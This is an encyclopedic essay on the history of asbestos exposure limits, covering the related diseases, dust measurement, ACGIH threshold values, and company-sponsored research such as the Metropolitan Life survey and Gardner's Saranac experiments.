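# Asbestos exposure limits and the doctrine of controlled use

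## Asbestos, its diseases and what an exposure limit claims

Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of fibrous minerals that withstand heat, friction and most chemicals. Manufacturers have used it in cement sheets, pipe coverings, brake linings, floor tiles and many other products. People who breathe its dust can develop asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. From about 1930, many doctors, factory hygienists and regulators nevertheless held that workers could handle asbestos safely if employers kept the dust below a set level. The resulting policy is called "controlled use", and defenders of the remaining asbestos trade still rely on it. Much of the argument over controlled use is about how much protection people think a dust limit provides, which depends on what the dust does and how it is measured.

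### The minerals

Asbestos is the name for six minerals, all listed in the title of *Asbestos (Chrysotile, Amosite, Crocidolite, Tremolite, Actinolite and Anthophyllite)* (2012), published by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a serpentine mineral with curly fibres and silicate units that form sheets. The other five are amphiboles, which have straight fibres and silicate units that form double chains. Of the amphiboles, industry mainly used crocidolite (blue asbestos) and amosite (brown asbestos). Nearly all the asbestos sold today is chrysotile. All six minerals cause cancer, but the amphiboles are considered more dangerous, partly because they stay in the lungs longer (Girardi, Brauer and colleagues, *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023*,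 2026).

Industry wanted asbestos because it is strong in tension, insulates, and can be woven into cloth. Its fibres are also very fine. Lemen and Landrigan (2017), in *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, quote a comparison by the journalist Paul Brodeur: about a million chrysotile fibrils fit side by side into an inch, compared with 3,800 glass fibrils or 630 human hairs. Each chrysotile fibril is therefore roughly 25 nanometres wide, far below the wavelength of visible light, which makes fibrils hard to count with a light microscope.

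Large-scale use of asbestos began around 1880, when companies opened the chrysotile fields of Quebec. Long fibres went into textiles, medium ones into cement pipes and brake linings, and short ones into floor tiles and roofing felt. According to IARC, industry eventually found more than 3,000 uses for asbestos, and world production peaked at about 5.09 million tonnes in 1975. Cement products accounted for about two thirds of consumption in 1980. Asbestos appealed to industry partly because heat, chemicals and living things hardly break it down, but this durability also makes the fibres harmful in the lung.

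### The diseases

Asbestosis was the first disease that doctors traced to asbestos dust. Inhaled fibres stay in the lung and cause lasting inflammation, which leads to scarring. *Disease burden of asbestos-related diseases in China (1990–2023) based on GBD estimates* (An, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the injury as irreversible. Asbestosis is more likely and more severe at higher doses, and *Changing Approaches to Assessment of Environmental Inhalation Risk* (Corn and Corn, 1995) links it to heavy exposure at work.

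Its latency, the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease, is hard to give as one figure because the exposure needed to cause the disease varies with the dustiness of the job and with the person. Corn and Corn describe the latency as shorter than that of the cancers. As a rough guide to the timescale, Lemen and Landrigan report that in a 1935 survey, 87% of American asbestos textile workers with more than fifteen years in the industry had changes on their lung X-rays.

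Lung cancer takes longer to appear, between 10 and 40 years according to Girardi and colleagues. It is also harder to attribute to asbestos, since smoking causes it too. The two exposures make each other worse. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) describes a substantially higher risk of lung cancer in people exposed to both, with the risk rising the more they smoke. Asbestos can cause lung cancer in people who have never smoked, but many asbestos workers did smoke, and an employer could blame cigarettes for any one of their cancers. Researchers also need a comparison group with similar smoking habits to detect the extra lung cancers among the many that would have happened anyway.

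Mesothelioma is the opposite case. It is rare and has few known causes besides asbestos, so a handful of cases in one workforce stands out. It is also the slowest of the three diseases. Girardi and colleagues give a latency of more than 15 years, with a median of 32, and the Australian government's *Chrysotile Asbestos Factsheet* (2025) puts the usual onset of symptoms at 20 to 40 years after exposure. Australians with the disease live for 11 months on average after diagnosis. The dose that brings it on can, in some people, be well below what asbestosis requires, so a limit that prevents scarring need not prevent mesothelioma. (Asbestos causes cancers of the larynx and the ovary as well, in smaller numbers.)

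These delays make it hard to check whether a limit works. A man who started in a mill at 20, in 1930, and developed mesothelioma after the median interval would fall ill in 1962, aged 52, quite possibly in another job and another town. A doctor who examined everyone at the mill in 1940 would have found him well.

### How many people die

The most recent worldwide figure comes from the 2023 edition of the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates deaths by cause for every country. Girardi and colleagues cite its estimate of about 230,698 deaths in 2023 from cancers due to asbestos at work, a total that excludes asbestosis. The 2019 edition is the best guide to the margin of error. *Global, regional, and national burden of non-communicable diseases attributable to occupational asbestos* uses that edition to derive 239,330 deaths, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 179,520 to 299,210.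 WHO's total of more than 200,000 a year, based on 2016 data, and the total of about 255,000 in *Surveillance of Non-Malignant Asbestos-Related Diseases in an Exposed Population* both fall inside that interval.

Nobody counts most of these deaths one by one. The GBD researchers start from mesothelioma, which they treat as having no other cause among the risk factors they study, and work backwards to exposure. For each country they compute

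(M − N) / (H − N)

where M is the country's death rate from mesothelioma, H the rate in a heavily exposed population and N the rate in an unexposed one. They read the ratio as a measure of how much of the population has been exposed, and then apply relative risks from published studies to work out what share of lung, laryngeal and ovarian cancers to blame on asbestos. It is an ingenious method, with an obvious weak point. If a country's hospitals fail to recognise mesothelioma, the country will look as if it had little asbestos, and its estimated lung cancers will shrink accordingly. An and colleagues warn their own readers that GBD figures are model outputs and not direct surveillance.

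Comparing estimates for one region suggests that the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval. Girardi and colleagues report about 37,600 asbestos cancer deaths in the United States, Canada and Greenland in 2023, with an interval from 29,300 to 47,800. Lemen and Landrigan (2017) put American deaths from *all* asbestos diseases at 12,000 to 15,000 a year. Canada has roughly a tenth of the region's people, too few to explain the difference. The gap is presumably in lung cancer, the estimate that depends most heavily on modelling. Lung cancer accounts for about 60% of the deaths in Lemen and Landrigan's breakdown, mesothelioma for 15 to 20% and asbestosis for about 10%. The best current figure is therefore 230,000 a year, but its order of magnitude is more reliable than its second digit.

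### Counting the dust

For about four decades from the 1920s, American hygienists measured dust with the impinger, which Leonard Greenburg and G. W. Smith devised in 1922. The instrument drives a measured amount of air into liquid, which traps the dust, and someone then counts the particles under a microscope. Hygienists reported the result in million particles per cubic foot of air (mppcf). This method counts every particle, and most of the particles in asbestos factories were not fibres. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), the professional body whose recommended limits much of industry followed, acknowledged this problem in 1962. In a passage that Corn and Corn reproduce, it called such counts "only an indirect measure of the risk of asbestosis", because long fibres matter much more than other particles.

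In the late 1960s the US Public Health Service switched to the membrane filter method. A pump pulls air through a thin cellulose filter, then a technician makes the filter transparent and counts only the fibres longer than 5 micrometres under a phase-contrast microscope. The unit is fibres per millilitre (f/ml), which is equivalent to fibres per cubic centimetre.

This removes the grit, but the count still leaves out two kinds of fibre. The rules exclude fibres shorter than 5 micrometres, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. *Fiber burden and asbestos-related diseases* (Ramada Rodilla, Calvo Cerrada and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research in which long fibres did more harm than short ones. The count misses the thinnest fibres only because a light microscope cannot show them, although the same review found that thinner fibres have a greater capacity to cause lung cancer.

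After the change of unit, older exposure records in mppcf had to be converted before they could be compared with the newer limits in f/ml. The usual tables equate 5 mppcf, the value that American hygienists used for decades, with about 30 f/ml, and 2 mppcf with 12. A cubic foot holds about 28,300 millilitres, so 5 million particles per cubic foot is about 177 particles per millilitre, and converting that to 30 f/ml assumes that roughly one particle in six is a countable fibre. But there is no reason why the proportion should be the same in a room where people weave asbestos cloth as in a mill where they crush rock. If one particle in twenty were a fibre, 5 mppcf would mean about 9 f/ml; if half were, it would mean 88. A single conversion factor ignores this possible tenfold difference, which makes any estimate based on one of what workers breathed in 1940 uncertain.

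Researchers measure exposure over a career in fibre-years, which are the concentration in f/ml multiplied by the number of years worked. Forty years at 2 f/ml and ten years at 8 f/ml both make 80 fibre-years, but the two careers may not be equally dangerous. One of the reviews that Ramada Rodilla and colleagues examined suggested that, for mesothelioma from amphiboles, short and heavy exposure carried more risk than long and light exposure. Fibre-years also leave out when the exposure happened, which matters a great deal for a disease with a median latency of 32 years.

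Suppose a worker breathes 10 cubic metres (10 million millilitres) of air in a shift, at 2 f/ml, a level that Britain later adopted as its standard. He inhales about 20 million countable fibres, plus any that the microscopist cannot see or does not count. He breathes some of them out, and his lungs clear others. IARC gives 10 fibres per *cubic metre* as typical of rural air, so the same volume of it would contain about 100.

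### What a limit can mean

The figure of 20 million fibres does not show whether the worker will fall ill. Whoever sets an exposure limit has to connect exposure to illness, and can mean one of two things by the limit. It can be a promise of safety, meaning that nobody exposed below this level gets the disease. Or it can be a judgement about acceptable risk, meaning that some people will still get the disease below this level, but few enough that society should accept it. The promise is a factual claim that evidence could disprove. The judgement requires an estimate of how many people will fall ill, then a decision on whether that is too many. Corn and Corn insist on keeping the estimate, which is scientific, separate from the decision, which depends on values.

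The best-known limits, ACGIH's threshold limit values (TLVs), blur the distinction. They began with a committee that ACGIH set up in 1941. Arnold and Illies, in *The TLV Journey*, define a TLV as a level below which people can spend their whole careers "with a reasonable expectation of not being adversely affected". TLVs are voluntary, and Arnold and Illies say the committee ignores cost and technical feasibility when it sets them. Corn and Corn cite critics who say that feasibility drove the older values. "Reasonable expectation" could mean a cautious promise of safety or an acceptance that some workers will be harmed. In 1946 the committee's own chairman, William Fredrick, was unsure what the numbers meant. He described one view that a limit should mark the concentration at which a worker "will just escape" injury, and another that it should be only a fraction of the harmful concentration,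 to leave a margin for error.

Both of Fredrick's versions assume that some concentration is harmless. This threshold model is sensible for many poisons, because the body can excrete a small dose or repair the damage it does. For substances that cause cancer, regulators have generally assumed a no-threshold model, in which risk is proportional to dose and is zero only at zero dose. The table compares the two models using invented numbers. Both give 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 100 fibre-years, and the threshold model has its threshold at 20 fibre-years.

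| Cumulative exposure (fibre-years) | Extra deaths per 1,000 workers, threshold model | Extra deaths per 1,000 workers, no-threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 | 24 |
| 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |

At high doses the models barely differ. At 10 fibre-years, in a workforce of 100,000, one predicts no deaths and the other 400.

Studies have the least power to distinguish the models at low doses. In a hypothetical factory with 500 workers, each with 20 fibre-years of exposure, the no-threshold model predicts 4 extra deaths from lung cancer. If 25 workers would be expected to die of lung cancer without the exposure, chance will commonly move that number by 5 in either direction, so a count of 29 would not show which model is right. A researcher could accurately report "no significant excess" at this factory even if the threshold model is wrong.

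Ramada Rodilla and colleagues found no study with an increased risk of lung cancer or mesothelioma below 0.1 f/ml, and concluded that there is little risk at such levels. But forty years at 0.1 f/ml is only 4 fibre-years, at which the invented no-threshold model above predicts fewer than 2 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. Few studies could detect an increase that small. The levels at which individual studies of mesothelioma found no effect also vary widely, from under 15 fibre-years in one group of workers to more than 800 in another. Inherited mutations make some people much more susceptible, so even if each person had a threshold, there might not be a usable one for a whole workforce. The reviewers themselves still call for a ban on all asbestos, in line with the position of WHO and the International Labour Organization that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe.

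In 1956 Herbert Stokinger, a longtime member of the TLV committee, told ACGIH's annual meeting that the limits were "nothing but educated guesses", as Lemen and Landrigan recount, and suggested an extra safety factor of 100 to 500 for substances that cause cancer. The committee did not apply one to asbestos, whose limit was then roughly 30 f/ml by the usual conversion. Stokinger's factors would have reduced it to about 0.06 to 0.3 f/ml, a range that includes today's American legal limit of 0.1 f/ml.

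## The first limits, 1930 to 1971

The limit of 5 mppcf that Stokinger's committee renewed in 1956 was based on a single American survey from 1938. The reasoning behind it was older and came from Britain, where factory inspectors had concluded that asbestosis would almost disappear if employers reduced the dust enough.

### The British survey

In February 1928 a British asbestos worker went into hospital with severe scarring of the lungs, which neither an infection nor any other dusty job could explain. The Factory Department of the Home Office knew of only two earlier deaths that doctors had connected with asbestos, and its survey of the industry in 1910–11 had found no serious hazard. It assigned a medical inspector, E. R. A. Merewether, and an engineering inspector, C. W. Price, to find out whether the case was isolated. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930) concluded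 that it was not, and that years of breathing asbestos dust caused a serious disease, which could kill even people who did not have tuberculosis.

Merewether did the medical half of the work. About 2,200 people in Britain spent their days in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust, and he examined 374 of them. He set aside 11 whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have damaged their lungs. Of the remaining 363, 95 had asbestosis. He had picked out long-serving workers on purpose, because they were scarce and he needed enough of them to study, so he warned readers not to conclude that a quarter of the workforce was ill. His corrected estimate was a little under one in eight, or a little under one in three among people with at least five years in the trade. The risk rose steeply with length of service:

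| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26 |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32 |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54 |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81 |

The true percentages were probably higher. All but one of these people were at work on the day Merewether saw them, so anyone too breathless to work was missing. He knew this, and during the inquiry he heard of former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints.

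To work out how much dust was tolerable, the inspectors compared dusty jobs with cleaner ones. They took about 50 air samples and expressed the results relative to spinning, one of the cleaner processes, which they set at 1. Dry weaving without exhaust ventilation was 1.95, and opening and sieving the raw fibre was 2.34. The spinners, a group that included people who plaited and braided yarn, also had much less asbestosis. Among people with 10 to 14 years' service, 2 of 30 spinners had it, compared with 22 of 45 workers in dustier processes.

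Merewether and Price inferred that less dust meant slower disease. To stop asbestosis from developing fully within an average working life, factories would have to make the air less dusty than it was during spinning. The inspectors expected the disease to decline greatly within a decade or so, and to disappear almost completely as dust control improved.

This inference was reasonable in 1930, but it rested on little evidence. Spinning was the least dusty work that the inspectors could study as a group, so they had no evidence about lower dust levels and could not say how far below the spinners' level dust had to fall. Only six of the spinners had worked for twenty years or more, and four of them had asbestosis. The goal was also only to slow the disease so that it would not fully develop during a working life, rather than to prevent it. A man could therefore retire with partly developed asbestosis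 even if the standard had worked as intended.

Nobody could have learned much about cancer from the survey either. Merewether was looking for scarring and tuberculosis, and by his own account the industry's great expansion had begun less than 30 years earlier, a shorter time than the median latency of mesothelioma.

According to Corn and Corn, regulations for the asbestos industry followed in 1931. They required factories to suppress dust, chiefly by exhaust ventilation, but set no numerical limit on how much could remain. The closest thing to a limit was the inspectors' own standard, which was the amount of dust in the air around a spinning frame.

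The regulations applied to the manufacture of asbestos goods, but Merewether and Price had noted that much asbestos work went on elsewhere. They considered the most important example to be the insulation of boilers, pipes, engines and parts of ships, much of it done by contractors who went aboard with their own staff. Neither the regulations nor the survey covered these men. Merewether had also excluded everyone who breathed mixed dust, in which asbestos commonly made up a fifth or less. His method was sound, since nobody could interpret the effects of mixed dust before understanding those of asbestos alone. But these omissions meant that the British evidence, and the remedy based on it, came from a small and unusual part of the exposed population.

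### Five million particles per cubic foot

American researchers were at first reluctant to propose a numerical limit. The 1935 X-ray survey of textile workers considered it "not practicable as yet" to set a standard, as Lemen and Landrigan report. It estimated that engineering controls could remove up to 75% of the dust and that removing more would cost too much. In 1938 a team from the US Public Health Service proposed a limit.

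Dreessen, Dallavalle and colleagues (1938), in *Asbestosis. Study of asbestosis in asbestos textile industry*, examined 541 employees of mills that used chrysotile and compared their health with dust levels measured by impinger. According to a later ACGIH summary, they found only three cases below 5 mppcf, all doubtful, and numerous well-marked cases above it. They therefore proposed 5 mppcf as the threshold. The summary survives in *Sequence of the ACGIH TLV for Asbestos*, a file that a company produced under a court order in Illinois.

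In passages that Lemen and Landrigan quote, the team wrote that new cases of asbestosis would apparently not occur if employers kept the dust below this level. They also wrote that the figure should serve "tentatively" and only "until better data are available". They acknowledged that most of the 541 workers had been in the industry for less than five years. Only 66 had been in it for more than ten.

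ACGIH's committee eventually pointed out in 1971 that the evidence was weaker for exposures below 5 mppcf. The whole case for the limit depended on 105 people, of whom 82 had been exposed for less than five years, 19 for between five and ten, and four for more than ten.

Merewether's figures can be used to estimate how many cases these 105 people would have had if they had breathed the same air as the British spinners, which he considered too dusty. He found no asbestosis in anyone with under five years' service. Among spinners, he found 2 cases in 40 people with five to nine years' service and 10 in 47 with ten or more. At those rates, the 82 Americans with under five years' service would have had no cases, the 19 with five to nine years about one, and the four with ten or more about one, for a total of about two. Dreessen and colleagues found three.

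The comparison is crude because the groups are small, doctors in the two countries may have used different criteria to diagnose asbestosis, and nobody had measured the air around the British spinners in mppcf. Still, the American result below the proposed limit is roughly what one would expect at a dust level at which most spinners had asbestosis after twenty years.

Only the four long-serving workers could provide evidence about the effects of exposure over a working lifetime. Even if all four were healthy, that evidence would be weak, because with a true risk of one in two, all four would stay healthy one time in sixteen by chance.

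Three of the 50 workers who had spent less than five years at 10 to 19.9 mppcf already had asbestosis. If lower dust levels only delayed the disease, as Merewether and Price had argued, some people at 5 mppcf would be expected to develop it after ten or fifteen years. The American survey included almost nobody who had been exposed for that long.

The survey also examined workers at only one point in time. As the committee wrote in 1971, "many of the ill were missing and the dead uncounted". People whose lungs fail tend to leave dusty jobs, so a survey of current workers covers newcomers and those still well enough to work. More than half of the American workers were under 30. Examining them could not have shown whether 5 mppcf protected against lung cancer and mesothelioma, which develop more slowly.

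### From tentative value to standing limit

The caveats were soon dropped. According to Lemen and Landrigan, seven states, among them California, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, had adopted 5 mppcf as a legal standard by 1942. South Carolina chose 15. ACGIH put 5 mppcf on its list in 1946 and reprinted it every year, and other American agencies adopted the figure in their own rules.

The committee first published a justification in 1962, in a volume documenting its limits. The asbestos entry, reproduced in *Sequence of the ACGIH TLV for Asbestos*, relied on the 1938 survey and did not mention how short the workers' service had been. It included a useful qualification, that the limit "relates to the prevention of asbestosis", but the committee dropped that sentence from the revised edition of 1966. Neither edition discussed cancer.

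Stokinger, by then chairman, told a symposium in Paris in 1963 that practically all the committee's limits contained a factor of safety. The asbestos limit does not appear to have contained one, because the committee had adopted unchanged the level below which the 1938 team found three doubtful cases.

During the Second World War the US Navy and the US Maritime Commission had a chance to test the figure on the men whom the British regulations had left out. Shipyards were using large amounts of asbestos to insulate pipes and turbines, and Fleischer and Drinker (1946), working with other naval health officers, studied the pipe coverers. Amosite pipe covering was attractive partly because it weighed only about 14 pounds per cubic foot. Navies had developed it when the Washington Treaty limited the tonnage of warships, and every pound saved on insulation could go into armour or guns. The survey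 therefore applied a limit derived from chrysotile in textile mills to amosite in shipyard pipe covering.

Lemen and Landrigan report that the survey covered four yards and found three cases of asbestosis among pipe coverers. The investigators estimated that all three men had worked in dust above 5 mppcf, and concluded that pipe covering was a safe occupation below that level. But the great majority of the workers had less than five years' exposure. Merewether had found no asbestosis in 89 people with that little service, many of whom worked in the dustier processes. A survey of new shipyard workers would therefore find very little disease whether or not the job was safe.

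Philip Drinker, one of the investigators, was the Maritime Commission's chief health consultant, and Arnold and Illies also list him among the six founding members of the committee that set ACGIH's limits. He acknowledged the pressures of wartime shipbuilding: "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime." The war was a reason to accept more risk for a few years, but it did not justify treating the results of those years as evidence about a whole career.

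By the mid-1950s, the objection to 5 mppcf concerned lung cancer as well as asbestosis. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll reported a tenfold excess of lung cancer among long-serving asbestos workers. Stokinger discussed Doll's result in a review of the year's toxicology, which is also in *Sequence of the ACGIH TLV for Asbestos*. He also discussed a Canadian study of 4,000 asbestos miners, which had found six lung cancers among 40 autopsied men with asbestosis and seven more among miners without it. He granted that one might conclude from this that asbestos could cause lung cancer without first causing asbestosis.

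He then cast doubt on the tenfold excess. He thought it might not be statistically significant, because there were few cases, and that other minerals in the asbestos, such as chromium and nickel, might have caused it. He recommended waiting for "a more impressive number of cases".

Stokinger's first objection, that the numbers were small, was weak because small numbers can be convincing when the excess is large. If one death is expected, ten or more would occur by chance about once in nine million trials. His second objection, that a contaminant might be responsible, was more serious because a significance test cannot rule that out. But using it as a reason to leave the limit unchanged was hard to reconcile with his argument, elsewhere in the same review, that anything shown to cause cancer in animals should count as a potential human carcinogen. There was already human evidence on asbestos,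 and he asked for more before the committee acted.

Yet Stokinger also called for an extra safety factor for carcinogens in 1956. Lemen and Landrigan write that he later changed his position and ignored the evidence on asbestos. The review suggests a simpler explanation, that at about the same time he both favoured a large safety factor for carcinogens in general and doubted that asbestos was one.

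### When the limit changed

Historians disagree about when ACGIH lowered its asbestos limit. Lemen and Landrigan date a reduction to 2 mppcf, or 12 f/ml, to 1968. Corn and Corn say ACGIH adopted that value in 1970. Egilman and Reinert write in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the old limit remained unchanged until 1971.

The confusion comes from the way the committee worked. It first published a new value under "Notice of Intended Changes", invited comments, and could leave the value there for years while the old one stayed in force. The annual lists transcribed in *Sequence of the ACGIH TLV for Asbestos* keep the two apart:

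| Year of list | Value in force | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1967 | 5 mppcf | none |
| 1968–1969 | 5 mppcf | 12 f/ml or 2 mppcf |
| 1970 | 5 mppcf | 5 f/ml |
| 1971–1973 | no figure printed, apparently by mistake; still 5 mppcf | 5 f/ml |
| 1974 | 5 f/ml | none |

On this evidence, ACGIH never adopted 2 mppcf. It proposed the value in 1968, replaced it with a stricter proposal in 1970, and adopted that one in 1974. Minutes in the same file support this sequence. They show that Stokinger presented 5 f/ml to the members in 1970 as an intended change that superseded 12 f/ml. The 1971 date probably reflects the new edition of the committee's documentation, published that year with 5 f/ml at the head of the asbestos entry. The tentative 1938 figure therefore formally stayed on ACGIH's list for 28 years. By the usual conversion, it was six times the limit that replaced it.

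The committee changed the unit partly out of necessity. At the 1970 meeting, a member from New York asked whether the committee really meant to abandon the particle count. Stokinger replied that 5 f/ml corresponded to a little under 1 mppcf, and that at such levels ordinary background dust made the count unreliable. A much lower limit therefore could not have been enforced with the impinger.

In the 1971 documentation, the committee also explained why it had abandoned the old limit. Besides criticizing the 1938 survey, it cited a study of two Pennsylvania textile plants with dust records going back to 1930 and 1948. Most exposures there had been below 5 mppcf, and many below 2, yet the researchers found 64 cases of asbestosis. They thought that 3 mppcf would not protect workers adequately and that even 2 might be hard to defend. Another study found asbestosis in insulation workers whose average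 exposure had very probably stayed within the old limit.

The new American limit of 5 f/ml was higher than a British committee had recently proposed. The British ceiling was 100 fibre-years, equivalent to 2 f/ml over a fifty-year career. The American committee considered thirty years a more realistic maximum for American workers, but thirty years at 5 f/ml is 150 fibre-years, so shorter careers do not account for the whole difference. The committee also cited measurements from 32 plants, in which 146 departments averaged less than 5 f/ml and 61 averaged more. About 70% of the departments therefore already met the new limit. The documentation includes this among the "considerations applicable to the American industrial scene", but does not give it as the reason for the choice.

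The 1938 team had spoken of new cases not appearing, but the committee now made a judgement about acceptable risk. It said the new limit would protect against asbestosis and reduce the risk of cancer to an "acceptably low" level, though nobody could promise to eliminate that risk. It did not estimate how many cancers would still occur at that limit.

### Company influence and scarce data

Some critics blame industry for how long the old limit lasted. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed the justifications for ACGIH's limits and found that for 104 substances, more than a sixth of the list, the committee had relied heavily or entirely on unpublished information from companies. In many cases nobody could produce the documents any longer, and Stokinger admitted that some of the information had arrived by telephone. A Dow Chemical toxicologist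 sat with the committee as a "liaison member" from 1970, and a DuPont hygienist joined in 1972. Company representatives then led the reviews of chemicals that their own employers sold. Hervey Elkins, a long-serving member from Massachusetts, complained when he retired in 1975 that many of these representatives recommended limits well above the ones their own plants used.

This account is damaging to the committee, but it explains much less about asbestos. The asbestos limit came from a government survey that anyone could read. Asbestos is not one of the 89 substances for which Castleman and Ziem judged unpublished company data to have been important alongside other evidence, or one of the 15 for which there was no other evidence. By the time the men from Dow and DuPont arrived, the asbestos limit was more than twenty years old and the committee was already trying to lower it.

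Companies did have privileged access before then. When the committee proposed its changes in 1968, it sent them to its own members, a professional association of hygienists, the chemical manufacturers' trade association and the Industrial Hygiene Foundation, an industry body, but not to any trade union. The foundation then sponsored a meeting in Cincinnati, where its members discussed the proposals for a day. Whatever they said about asbestos, the committee does not appear to have given in to them, because its next proposal was stricter.

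The committee says it had too little evidence to work with. Arnold and Illies write that very few chemicals had been scientifically evaluated when the committee began, and that it relied on the judgement of industry professionals where data were missing. Stokinger's complaints from the time support this account. In 1964 he told the chemical manufacturers that he could not recall industry volunteering a significant amount of data in 13 years, and in 1969 he called their contribution on new substances "pathetic". German officials later checked 150 limits from their own list, which had started as a copy of ACGIH's, and found sufficient evidence for fewer than a tenth of them. Compared with the evidence for other limits, a survey of 541 workers looked like unusually good support.

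The two explanations overlap more than either side admits. Data were scarce in part because companies held the exposure and illness records and had no duty to share them. Asbestos manufacturers, for instance, had paid for animal experiments and kept the cancer results from being published. A company can influence a limit by withholding data, and a committee that relies on data that companies volunteer has no way to detect this.

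Scarce data is a poor excuse in the case of asbestos, though. When the committee criticized the 1938 survey in 1971, it relied largely on the survey's own figures. Those figures, in print for 33 years, showed the workers' ages, their short service and that four people had worked for more than ten years at concentrations below the limit. A careful reader could have made the same criticism in 1946, and the committee had members equipped to make it, including Drinker, a founder. Another founder, Alan Dooley, was probably the A. Dooley who helped write a 1935 report on asbestos plants for the state of Pennsylvania. That inquiry had been unable to settle on a safe concentration.

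Egilman and Reinert go further, arguing that the limit was known to be inadequate when it was first proposed. The word "tentatively" in the 1938 text shows only that the team knew its evidence was thin, not that it knew the limit would fail. Of the two causes in their subtitle, "Scientific Indifference and Corporate Influence", the first has much better evidence for the years before 1968. The committee's members were volunteers with a long list of substances to review, most of which had far less evidence behind them than asbestos did. They probably saw little reason to reopen an entry that already had a government survey behind it.

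## Company-sponsored research in North America, 1929 to 1958

Between 1929 and 1958, North American asbestos companies paid for three large research projects on the harm caused by asbestos: a survey of textile workers, a long series of animal experiments, and a study of lung cancer among Quebec miners. All three led to published papers, but the papers did not show what the companies had asked the researchers to change or leave out. Most of these requests came to light only from the 1970s onward, when lawyers for sick workers obtained the companies' letters.

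### The Metropolitan Life survey

In 1929 officials of the American asbestos industry asked the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company to find out whether dust was harming their workers and, if so, what to do about it. Anthony Lanza, a doctor on the insurer's staff, led the work. His team X-rayed textile workers, studied the dust in their mills, and published the results in January 1935 in *Public Health Reports*, the journal of the US Public Health Service. The published results included the worst finding, that 87% of the longest-serving workers had changes on their X-rays.

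The introduction to *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel, 1935) described the industry of 1929 as apparently "quite uninformed" that asbestosis existed. This description was generous, given the earlier events that Lemen and Landrigan report. American and Canadian insurers had begun refusing to cover asbestos workers not long after 1918, a foreman in Massachusetts had filed a compensation claim in 1927, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had run an editorial on the disease in January 1928. Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel worked for a life insurance company, which was well placed to know at least about the insurers' refusals.

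Company lawyers read the paper before it appeared. In December 1934 Vandiver Brown, the general counsel of Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, asked Lanza to include everything favourable in the survey and to make nothing unfavourable look worse than the facts warranted. The lawyers also wanted the paper to distinguish asbestosis from silicosis, the scarring that silica dust causes, and describe asbestosis as the milder disease. The companies had a financial interest in this distinction because states were deciding which dust diseases employers would have to compensate.

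The doctors may have agreed with the lawyers that asbestosis was milder than silicosis. *An Early Study of Pulmonary Asbestosis Among Manufacturing Workers* (Borron et al., 1997) reconstructs another survey, which Lanza and Frank Meriwether carried out in 1932 on all 1,140 employees of one asbestos manufacturer. Their original conclusions do not survive, but related documents from the time suggest that they held this view. It was defensible in the 1930s because silicosis left people extremely vulnerable to tuberculosis, as the 1935 paper noted, and tuberculosis was a major killer. If the lawyers persuaded the doctors to print something they already believed, the lawyers did not falsify anything, but they did influence which of the doctors' beliefs the public read.

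The 1932 survey, which stayed unpublished for 65 years, found dust disease of the lungs in 327 people, or 29% of the workforce. Nearly two thirds of them had also worked in other dusts, mostly coal, so asbestos was not necessarily the cause of every case. But about 118 had breathed no harmful dust except asbestos, and publishing these cases in 1935 would have added a lot to what American doctors knew.

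Brown's aims are plainer in his letters to Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, another large manufacturer. In October 1935, the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, wanted to print an article about asbestosis. Simpson wrote to Brown that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off the companies would be, and Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. Neither man disputed that the disease was real. Lanza's paper had been in print for nine months, so they could not hide its findings, but they could try to limit how many people in the trade read about them.

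### Gardner's mice

The Saranac Laboratory, at Saranac Lake in New York State, was the leading American centre for animal research on dust diseases. Its director, Leroy Gardner, had been studying asbestos since the 1920s. In 1936 Brown organised a group of companies to pay for more of this work. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a law firm's podcast, reports that the companies would own the results and decide whether and in what form to publish them.

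A law firm's podcast is not a neutral source, but one of the companies confirmed the main point in a letter. *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), sent to Brown by the manufacturer Keasbey & Mattison, describes a Saranac report as confidential and "the property of those who advanced the funds".

*Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995), by Gerrit Schepers, a South African doctor who later directed the laboratory, gives the fullest account of what followed. Schepers writes that Gardner described his findings in quarterly reports to the sponsors from 1932 to 1946 but did not publish them in journals, because he lacked permission. This is slightly too strong, since the companies could block publication but did not block everything. Gardner published a paper on chrysotile in 1942, which his successors at the laboratory, Vorwald, Durkan and Pratt, cite in *Experimental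 Studies of Asbestosis* (1950).

Gardner's main experiment ran from 1936 to 1942. Guinea pigs breathed long-fibre chrysotile for up to 34 months at about 5 mppcf, the limit that the Public Health Service proposed for workers in 1938. A group of mice that breathed chrysotile during the same period did not develop asbestosis, but many developed tumours. Gardner's handwritten notes on 11 of the mice survive, and Schepers printed a transcript, which the table summarises.

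| What Gardner recorded | Mice |
|---|---|
| Large lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
| Lung tumour, with many more tumours in the abdomen | 1 |
| Possible fibrosarcoma that began between the lungs and grew into them | 1 |
| Lung mass, either a tumour or the result of an abscess | 1 |
| Adenomas (benign tumours) of the lung | 4 |
| Well-defined lung mass, possibly benign | 1 |
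| No tumour | 2 |

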